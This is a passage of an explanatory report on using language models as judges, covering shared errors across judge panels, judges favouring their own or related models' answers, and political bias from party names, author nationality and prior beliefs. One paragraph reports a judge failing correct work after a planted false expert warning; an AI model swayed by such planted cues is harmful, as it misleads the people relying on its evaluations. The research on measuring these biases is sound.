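When judges share errors, they agree unanimously more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. Three judges can agree on 79 percent of posts and still be wrong on about one in seven of those posts.

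When judges differ in quality, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 70 percent, their majority is right only 86.8 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent. The researcher would then do better to use the best judge alone, provided there are enough trusted labels to identify it.

### How far models share their errors

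A common way to summarise a panel is its effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) both used this formula. Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The judges in Hossain et al. chose the better of two answers to a prompt.

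| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel.

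The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot answers, the models were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time. Consistent with this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across a much larger set of models, that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

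Choosing models from different developers does not reliably prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models' errors were more independent. But the small models also made more errors, and the majority vote of all 11 judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

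People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors and cites earlier research that found a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions.

None of these tests used political coding, so the exact figures may not carry over. Kohli also counted any departure from the majority of 100 human readers as an error, even on items that divided those readers. When nine models share an unpopular reading of an ambiguous sentence, that reading may be defensible, but their agreement is not nine separate pieces of evidence for it.

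This also affects significance tests. Ten judges that each compare two systems on 100 items produce 1,000 votes but far fewer independent observations. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating the votes as independent produced a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

### A panel that grades political answers

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a panel of three language models to study political sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to shift its stance towards the user's. Thirteen models commented on short news items about policy dilemmas, sometimes after receiving the user's political identity, opinion, or both. The judges, open models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and Fu and colleagues averaged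 the scores. The table shows how similarly pairs of judges ranked the results.

| What the judges' scores measured | Rank correlation between pairs of judges |
|---|---|
| Stance with no information about the user | At least 0.91 |
| Shift after the user's identity | At least 0.62 |
| Shift after the user's identity and opinion | 0.38 to 0.76 |

The judges agreed least about the shifts, which the study was designed to measure. This is partly because a shift is the difference between two scores and so contains the errors in both.

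Fu and colleagues then checked the panel against people. They chose 100 answers from the condition with both identity and opinion, because the judges agreed least there, and three volunteers from their lab rated each answer from −3 to +3. The judges' average score correlated moderately with the volunteers' average (0.63), which means the panel usually got the direction right but could be far off on individual answers. Fu and colleagues do not report how well the volunteers agreed with one another, so some of the gap may come from the human ratings.

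The volunteers did not rate any answers from the condition with no information about the user, so the figure of 0.91 shows that three models ranked those answers alike, but not whether people would have agreed.

Fu and colleagues focus on shifts partly because a constant bias cancels out. If a judge scores every answer two points too far left, subtracting one score from another removes the error. The bias does not cancel if it depends on the answer, for example if a judge exaggerates the slant of answers that echo a conservative user but not of those that echo a liberal one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may remain and advise caution about the size of the shifts and the ranking of models when users stated both their identity and their opinion.

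### Using disagreement to direct experts

Disagreement within a panel can also show a person which texts to read. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this for political texts, since their models disagreed more where people did. He, Zhou and colleagues tested a version of it on the tutoring project. Six models from different developers applied the experts' first codebook, which had 29 categories, to 6,595 new excerpts. The researchers measured disagreement on each excerpt as

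$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where *p*c is the share of the *n* models that chose category *c*. With six models, *D* is 0 if they all agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if they choose six different categories.

The two experts then helped a model improve the codebook in three ways. They edited revisions that the model had drafted from the disagreements, answered questions it generated about unclear rules, or, without seeing the models' labels, labelled 120 disputed excerpts and explained each label. To compare the resulting codebooks, the researchers had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other excerpts and checked the models' combined labels against the experts' consensus.

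| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited the model's revisions (best version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed excerpts and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | About 300 hours on the whole project |

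Like a good adjudication meeting, the most successful method produces independent labels, written reasons and corrected rules. The model alone could find the disputed cases but could not predict which side the experts would take.

The time savings are smaller than they look, because the experts' three hours drew on everything they had learned in six months on the project. The study shows that labels with reasons helped more than editing did. But it had no comparison group in which experts labelled randomly chosen excerpts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed cases. Tutoring categories also provoke less political conflict than a category like "dehumanising", on which two experts might never agree.

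### Errors that every judge shares

Review based on disagreement can't catch a mistake that all the models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give formulas for the size of this blind spot. For two judges with the same error rate *p* on a yes-or-no question, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share of one judge's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing is

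$$C = (1-p)(1-\rho)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 posts and two judges, each wrong on 200, assuming that a person reviews every disagreement and always decides correctly.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one judge's errors exposed | 80% | 35% |
| Posts sent to the reviewer | 320 | 141 |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 130 |
| Final accuracy | 96% | 87% |

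When the two judges' errors are correlated, the reviewer has fewer disagreements to read and the project appears to be going better, but more than three times as many errors remain as when the errors are independent. In political coding, some of these errors may be on ambiguous posts that both judges happened to read the same way.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. When they read true-or-false verdicts from the models' internal activity, that share was 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 percent for pairs from different families, even though the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

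Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human labels. The researcher gives each model a statement and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A researcher could do the same with "this post dehumanises immigrants" and "this post does not dehumanise immigrants". After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It misses errors when the models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

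Finding the remaining errors requires labels from outside the panel, including for posts on which the models agree. In the example with correlated errors, 859 posts never reach the reviewer, and the panel mislabels 130 of them. A person who codes a random 100 of those posts without seeing the judges' labels should find about 15 errors.

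## Self-preference: whether a judge favours its own answers

When a language model grades chatbots' answers, some of those answers may be its own. Self-preference means rating them higher than their quality warrants. Several other things can look like self-preference. The judge's own answer may deserve the top score. The judge may also favour any text in a familiar style, including text written by a person, or favour all models from one developer. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding which model wrote each answer does not remove a preference for a familiar style, and switching to another model from the same developer may not remove a bias towards that developer.

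### Why a raw gap proves nothing

In this constructed example, three judges score their own and other models' answers out of 10. People score the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Judge | Judge's scores (own, others') | Judge's gap | People's scores (own, others') | People's gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6 | 2 | 8, 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8, 6 | 2 | 7, 7 | 0 | 2 |
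| C | 6, 6 | 0 | 5, 7 | −2 | 2 |

Judges A and B have the same gap, but only B favours itself. Judge C has no gap but is as biased as B, because it scores its own answers as equal to the others when they are worse.

Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with people's scores isn't enough either. If judge A added a point to every score, it would rate its own answers and everyone else's above the human ratings by the same amount. The excess, which is the difference between those two gaps, would still be 0.

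### Adding a measure of quality

Early studies often lacked this comparison. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) report in *Play Favorites* that Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' choices with people's in 2023, and treated a judge's extra wins for its own answers as a sign of bias. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues compared judges' scores for their own texts with their scores for other models' texts. They found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. In a comparison like theirs, a real difference in quality can look like bias.

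Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, added "gold judgments" as a control. Three models that were not under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) also chose between the answers, and their combined choice stood in for true quality:

$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

Here *w* is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers win, first according to the judge and then according to the gold judgments. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers by this measure. It chose them over Llama 3.1-70B's 52.3 percent of the time, while the gold judgments chose them 54.5 percent of the time. Comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's instead made Qwen seem to favour itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers in only 50.0 percent of the same pairs.

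Small models showed much more bias. It was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The 2.1-point figure is hard to interpret because the gold judgments are imperfect. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the gold judgments matched the human choice 74 times. The gold and human judgments gave one model's answers win rates of 66 and 63 percent, a larger difference than the 2.1-point bias.

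Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether style mattered by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. This cut the bias of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.7 points to 7.2. Much of its apparent self-preference therefore depended on wording, though rewriting may also have hidden some differences in quality.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings instead. Three trained people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many extra points each judge gave its own answers, and those of other models from the same developer, when human ratings were equal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower.

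Agreement among the three human raters was low, with an average alpha of 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81 percent of the time. Noisy ratings are an imperfect control for quality, so if GPT-4o's answers were better in ways the ratings didn't capture, some of that advantage could appear as self-preference in the regression.

### Tasks with a right answer

The best control for answer quality is an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the key showed whether a judge that chose its own answer was right to do so.

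Strong models were mostly right to prefer their own answers. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 percent of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

These two figures are compatible because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge's answer is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons and wrong in the other five. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the five, it is right in about 96 percent of the cases where it chooses itself (95 out of 99), but it also chooses itself in 80 percent of the cases where its answer is wrong.

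### Questions the judge got wrong

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. It has, after all, just failed the question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing answer stayed the same. They then subtracted one probability from the other:

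$$\text{self-preference} = p(\text{choose own wrong answer}) - p(\text{choose another model's wrong answer})$$

On the knowledge questions, Llama 3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4 percent and other models' wrong answers about 42.1 percent. Only the difference of 23.3 points counts as self-preference. On mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9 percent and other models' about 37.6 percent, so it did not favour its own.

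Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including both led by Chen. On average, it accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured preference for the judge's own inferior answers. This figure matches the simple average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 experiments they list, excluding four on news summaries. Some reductions exceeded 100 percent because the judge chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. These raised the average, offsetting experiments in which much of the bias remained. About half of the experiments still showed statistically significant self-preference with the control.

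The 89.6 percent is therefore a share of the measured effect, although the plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* calls it a share of "reported instances". It does not mean that 89.6 percent of judges or verdicts are free of bias.

One objection is that the other model's mistake might be easier to spot than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. But for open-ended tasks such as translation, they had no answer key and relied on other models to decide which answers were worse.

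Even when the control shows no self-preference, a judge can still give its own answers an unfair advantage. Suppose two models each give the only right answer to 50 of 100 questions, and one of them is the judge. It recognises all 50 of its own right answers and guesses on the 50 it got wrong, so it awards itself about 75 wins when it deserves 50. This makes the comparison between the two models wrong, even though the judge would have guessed in the same way between answers from two other models.

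### Twenty models and a structured rubric

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, once in each order.

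The table shows how often four of the models chose their own answer both times. The baseline is how often they chose a given answer both times when neither answer was theirs.

| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

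Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Most of the capable models were not neutral either. Of the thirteen that could pick out a clearly better answer at least 80 percent of the time, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three fell in between.

The baseline corrects for how often a judge makes a firm choice, but probably not for its style preferences. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them would score above the baseline even if it favoured everyone's long answers equally. The differences also depend on which pairs GPT-5 and Gemini classified as equal in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, their classifications of pairs as equal or unequal matched those of human experts 79.8 percent of the time.

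Yang, Hu and colleagues then tried a structured rubric on four of the models that favoured themselves most. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9 percent, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller. The test did not cover models like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was biased against its own answers.

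### Models from the same developer

A judge can favour its developer's other models even when it grades none of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from four families of open models. Each judge compared answers from all four families, and no model judged its own answers. The raw gaps between how each judge treated its own family and the others almost exactly followed the quality of the families' answers. In this raw comparison, the Qwen judge appeared to favour Qwen by 16 points, and the Yi judge appeared not to favour Yi at all.

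Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The table shows the average share of credit that each family's answers received. Answers received half credit when a judge changed its choice after the order was reversed. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
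| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured their own family, and Yi did so as much as Qwen. The average effect was 6.7 points, which could reorder a ranking. In the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public ranking of chatbots, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than that.

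Familiar wording may explain much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Those answers were more predictable to the judge, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. However, these were fairly weak judges from 2024, and reversing the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases.

Training data can also link a judge to another developer's model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined judges grading models trained on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. Its measure of undue favour averaged 23.6 percent when the judge itself had generated the data, 8.9 percent when a model from the judge's series had, and 2.8 percent when a model from a different series in the same family had. A judge from another company is therefore less independent if the model it grades was trained on that judge's output.

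### Where the studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether stronger models are fairer, partly because they measure different things. Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged over all answers and found less bias in larger models. Chen, Wei and colleagues looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and found that stronger models favoured those answers more often. Both can be true if stronger models make fewer mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues still found more self-preference in larger models after applying their control, whereas Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear relationship between self-preference and the quality of a model's answers.

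Findings differ on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues found this benefit inconsistent when they applied their control, and Qwen models sometimes got worse. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' tests, reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

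The size of the remaining bias is also in dispute. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether answers met yes-or-no criteria. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing answers as those of unrelated models. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the tasks by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but fell to zero in the easiest.

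This seems to contradict Roytburg and colleagues' result, but the two controls differ. Two tasks can be equally hard to judge overall even if GPT-5 misunderstood only one of them and so wrote faulty code for it. The same misunderstanding could then make it miss the fault. Replacing its answer with another model's identical mistake would test that explanation, but grouping tasks by difficulty does not. The ratio of 20 is also less alarming than it sounds, because 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct and it rarely passed failing answers, including its own.

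Pombal and colleagues' results on medical advice are closer to political grading because many of the criteria called for judgement. GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy.

### Political answers have no answer key

None of these studies used political answers, and a brief search of research papers found no direct test of self-preference on them, so the size of the effect in political grading is unknown. The strongest controls can't be used there either, because they require a known correct answer. If two chatbots answer the earlier question about migrants "pouring" over a border, researchers can't look up which reply is less slanted, so they can't separate justified preference from harmful preference or identify a "wrong" answer to swap.

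In political grading, a judge can also appear to favour its own answers because it writes and grades with the same idea of what is neutral. A model that has learned to treat one way of describing immigration as neutral will probably write that way and grade by the same standard. It would then rate its own reply as even-handed without recognising it as its own. A judge can also react to the opinions or party names in a text, a related problem that can occur whoever wrote the text.

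Some controls for answer quality don't require an answer key. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then grade all the selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others. But after using other judges' scores to adjust for the strength of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the study found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. Because the models wrote no text, the study couldn't detect a preference for familiar wording, which could arise when models judge written political answers.

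To use a similar design for political answers, a researcher needs at least three judges to grade every chatbot. In this hypothetical example, each judge scores the answers for even-handedness out of 10.

| | Answers by A | Answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 |

If judge A scores its own answers two points above judge B's, and judge B scores both sets equally, judge A may be favouring itself by two points, judge B may be favouring itself by two points, or each may be favouring itself by one. The same ambiguity arises when Claude and GPT-5 grade each other's political answers. Adding more judges can show which of the two is unusual, but most of them may share a political lean.

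Using a judge from another developer removes direct self-preference and most favour for related models. This works best if that developer has no chatbot in the comparison. A panel of judges from different model families is another option, though Pombal and colleagues found that combining five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

Hiding authorship from the judge takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by 0.43 points on average, and the selection's true source had no significant effect. Researchers should also remove chatbots' names from the answers, since a chatbot may identify itself there.

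A judge may still respond to familiar wording after the names are removed. Rewriting every answer in one style would reduce this, but it's risky for political text. If the rewriting model changes "undocumented" to "illegal", it changes the slant the judge is supposed to measure.

The most direct check is to have people rate a sample of answers under the conditions already described for testing a judge. If the sample includes answers from both the judge and other chatbots, the researcher can calculate the excess as in the first table. If the difference between the judge's score and the human score typically varies by about two points from answer to answer, the researcher could use 100 of the judge's answers and 100 others to estimate the excess to within about 0.55 points. That is enough to detect a bias of one point but not one of 0.3.

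If the raters and the judge share a political lean, both may call the judge's slanted answers even-handed, in which case the excess will be zero. Reporting the excess separately for left-leaning and right-leaning raters would show whether the finding depends on the raters' politics.

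## Political bias in the judge: source labels, party names and prior beliefs

A judge can react to a text's politics even when the judge has no connection to the author. Prior-belief bias occurs when a judge's agreement with a text's content or source changes a rating that should not depend on that agreement. Here, a language model "agrees" with a claim if its training has made it likely to endorse the claim when asked.

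### When a source should change the label

A coder can have good reason to change a label after learning the source. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This is probably a promise of help if it comes from a left-wing party and of restrictions if it comes from an anti-immigration party, so a coder who has to decide which stance the sentence expresses would be right to use the party's name.

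The codebook determines which facts about a source are relevant. Under the earlier sample entry for dehumanisation, the author's attitude to immigration does not matter, so the border post's label should not change if an anti-immigration politician turns out to have written it. Information that the author was only reporting someone else's words could change the label, because the entry excludes reported speech.

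A coder can rely too much on a text's source, even when the source is relevant. If a coder labels every unclear sentence from an anti-immigration party as hostile, a study comparing hostility across parties will partly measure the coder's prior assumptions about them.

### Party names on Austrian manifestos

Political scientists tested the effect of party names on human coders before they tested it on models. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the real party names and then randomly added one of four party names or none. A coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" or the same sentence beginning "We Greens". The coders classified each statement as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear about immigration.

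Because the party names were assigned at random, any average difference between them had to come from the human coders. The coders rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the name of the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The names of the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right People's Party had no detectable effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model coded all five versions of every statement ten times at temperature 0. The table compares the results using regression coefficients. A coefficient above 0 means the name made a more positive label more likely, and one below 0 means it made a more negative label more likely.

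| Party name added | Ten people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 |

The models reacted in the same directions as people, but they also reacted to the two centrist names. The evidence that people and models differ is good for the Social Democrats but weak for the People's Party. Each human coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.39, so the human effect of the People's Party name could be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.30, a range that includes the models' −0.37.

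The table probably also exaggerates how much more sensitive the models were than the human coders. Its coefficients measure an effect relative to the random variation in the coding. Ten people vary more than a model at temperature 0, so the human coefficients would be smaller even if a name shifted people's readings as much as the models'.

Averaged over all statements, the Greens' name raised the models' share of "positive" labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised their share of "negative" labels by 17.2 points. The effect was much larger for a statement of average leaning, which the models mostly coded as neutral when no party was named. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), reports that the Greens' name had an effect of 45.6 points on such a statement, compared with 22 points for people. The models relied most on the party name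 when the text offered few cues, and Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found signs that people do the same.

The models' changes also went in one direction. Of the statements that GPT-4o coded as neutral when no party name was shown, 18 percent became positive under the Social Democrats' name and none became negative. People who changed a neutral label under that name chose positive and negative about equally often, so their changes roughly cancelled out in the totals, while GPT-4o's made the party's score more positive.

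Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. With that instruction, the names of the two left-wing parties shifted labels in a positive direction even more than before.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test on 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive subjects, and found no consistent differences between party names. They suggest that a name matters most where the party has a well-known position. This check therefore matters more in a study of immigration or abortion than in one of road maintenance.

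All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current models. A related study, *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), compared human and model labels of ideology in political news. On strongly partisan topics, models and people agreed on how an article's sentiment towards the topic related to its perceived ideology. But the models overstated the strength of that relationship, and further training on human labels reduced the exaggeration without eliminating it. As with party names, the models applied a real association too strongly.

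### Naming the author's country

A larger experiment varied the author's nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, from 0 to 100 percent, under ten conditions. Each condition gave either no source, a human author (of unstated, French, Chinese or American nationality), or an AI author. This produced 192,000 ratings.

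When no source was given, the models' average ratings were mostly above 90 percent. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study, presents this as agreement among the models. But the ratings measure how far the models agreed with model-written statements. They are weak evidence that the models would code a wider range of human opinion without bias.

Naming a source changed the ratings, most when the supposed author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, lowered its ratings by 6 points on average across all topics. On statements about Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, its ratings fell by 24 points and those of xAI's Grok 2 fell by 14. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by less than 3 points on the same statements, and the drop for Mistral's model was not statistically significant.

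Some individual ratings fell to 0 percent when the author's country was named. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare at 95 percent for "a person" and 0 percent for "a person from the USA".

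Germani and Spitale argue that the models infer what someone from that country is supposed to think and rate the statement against that view, rather than showing hostility towards a nationality. If so, the models rated whether the statement suited its author instead of answering the question they were given. A codebook that defined the rating precisely might prevent some of this, but the experiment did not test one. In coding, the same inference could lead a judge to misread a post that clearly supports Taiwanese independence because the author's profile mentions Beijing.

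Most of the other source effects were small. Three of the four models rated statements less than one point lower when they were attributed to an AI than when no source was given. DeepSeek's ratings of statements about Gaza rose by about one point when they were attributed to a Chinese author.

Misleading cues can also affect judges outside politics, even when the judges have access to the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could inspect a database to check whether another program had moved all 200 rows correctly. It confirmed that all 200 were there, but after a false warning that appeared to come from an expert, it scored the job 0.70 and failed it. Without the warning, it scored the job 0.99.

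### Rating a claim by whether it is true

A judge's rating can also depend on what a text claims, even when no source is named. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of short arguments from 1 to 7. Some were bare assertions, which ought to score low whatever they assert. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1, but gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6 and praised its "reliance on evidence", though it contains none. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

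Zahraei and colleagues compared how models rated false or harmful claims with how they rated the negations of those claims. On average, every model rated the negations higher. The largest average gap was 3.4 points, for a version of the open model Tulu 3 on misinformation. On harmful claims, the gap was 2.5 points for DeepSeek v3.2, 1.6 for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for a small Qwen model.

The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed, but none removed the gap. They also read the models' explanations for high scores given to bare assertions, and 88 percent of these explanations mentioned the missing evidence.

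These ratings might be justified if true claims really are more persuasive, so Zahraei and colleagues tested for the bias with an invented man, Soriel Anvik, about whom nothing is true or false. They trained a small open model on 1,002 documents that praised him, and its rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. Training the original model on critical documents had the reverse effect. These changes were among the largest, and the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The experiment shows that a trained belief can cause this bias, but it does not measure how strong the bias is after ordinary training, because the model went through the documents dozens or hundreds of times.

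The implications for everyday political disagreement are less clear. The dataset from Zahraei and colleagues also includes subjective claims, but the main gaps they report come from misinformation and harmful claims. Training pushes a model strongly against bleach cures and racist stereotypes. The model may have a much weaker leaning on how high income tax should be, and so a smaller gap.

Some of their examples are closer to political coding. Google's Gemma 2 gave a 7 to the bare assertion that Black people should be allowed to own property. It gave the same sentence about white people a 1, with the explanation that it perpetuated racism. A model might be reacting to what such a sentence usually implies, since people who insist on white people's rights often have a political purpose. But that inference should not affect the score if the codebook covers only the argument's quality.

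People also use agreement with their prior beliefs as one shortcut for deciding which arguments to trust, according to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. A researcher can recruit human coders with opposing views and compare their labels, but finding two capable models with opposing views is harder.

### Where the judge puts the centre

A scale from left to right needs a midpoint, and a judge may put it in the wrong place. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, used three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to score chatbots' answers from −100, fully conservative, to +100, fully liberal. They checked the judges with three control answers:

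| Control answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 |
| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 |

The judges separated the three answers well, but on average they scored the balanced one as moderately liberal. Their scores for that answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so comparing the judges with one another would not have revealed the skew.

The scoring system may partly explain this result. Judges rated each answer on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative, and the system combined the ratings into one score. "Moral certainty" appears to count as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal. An answer that carefully weighs both sides will show more nuance than certainty, so its score would lean liberal whatever the judge's own politics. There was also only one balanced answer, and it was the researchers who judged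 it to be balanced.

The position of the midpoint affects the benchmark's results. Seven of the eight chatbots tested had average scores between about 25 and 39. If the midpoint were the balanced answer's score instead of 0, they would lean left by about 9 to 23 points. Grok, whose score of −8 was not significantly different from 0, would lean right by 23.

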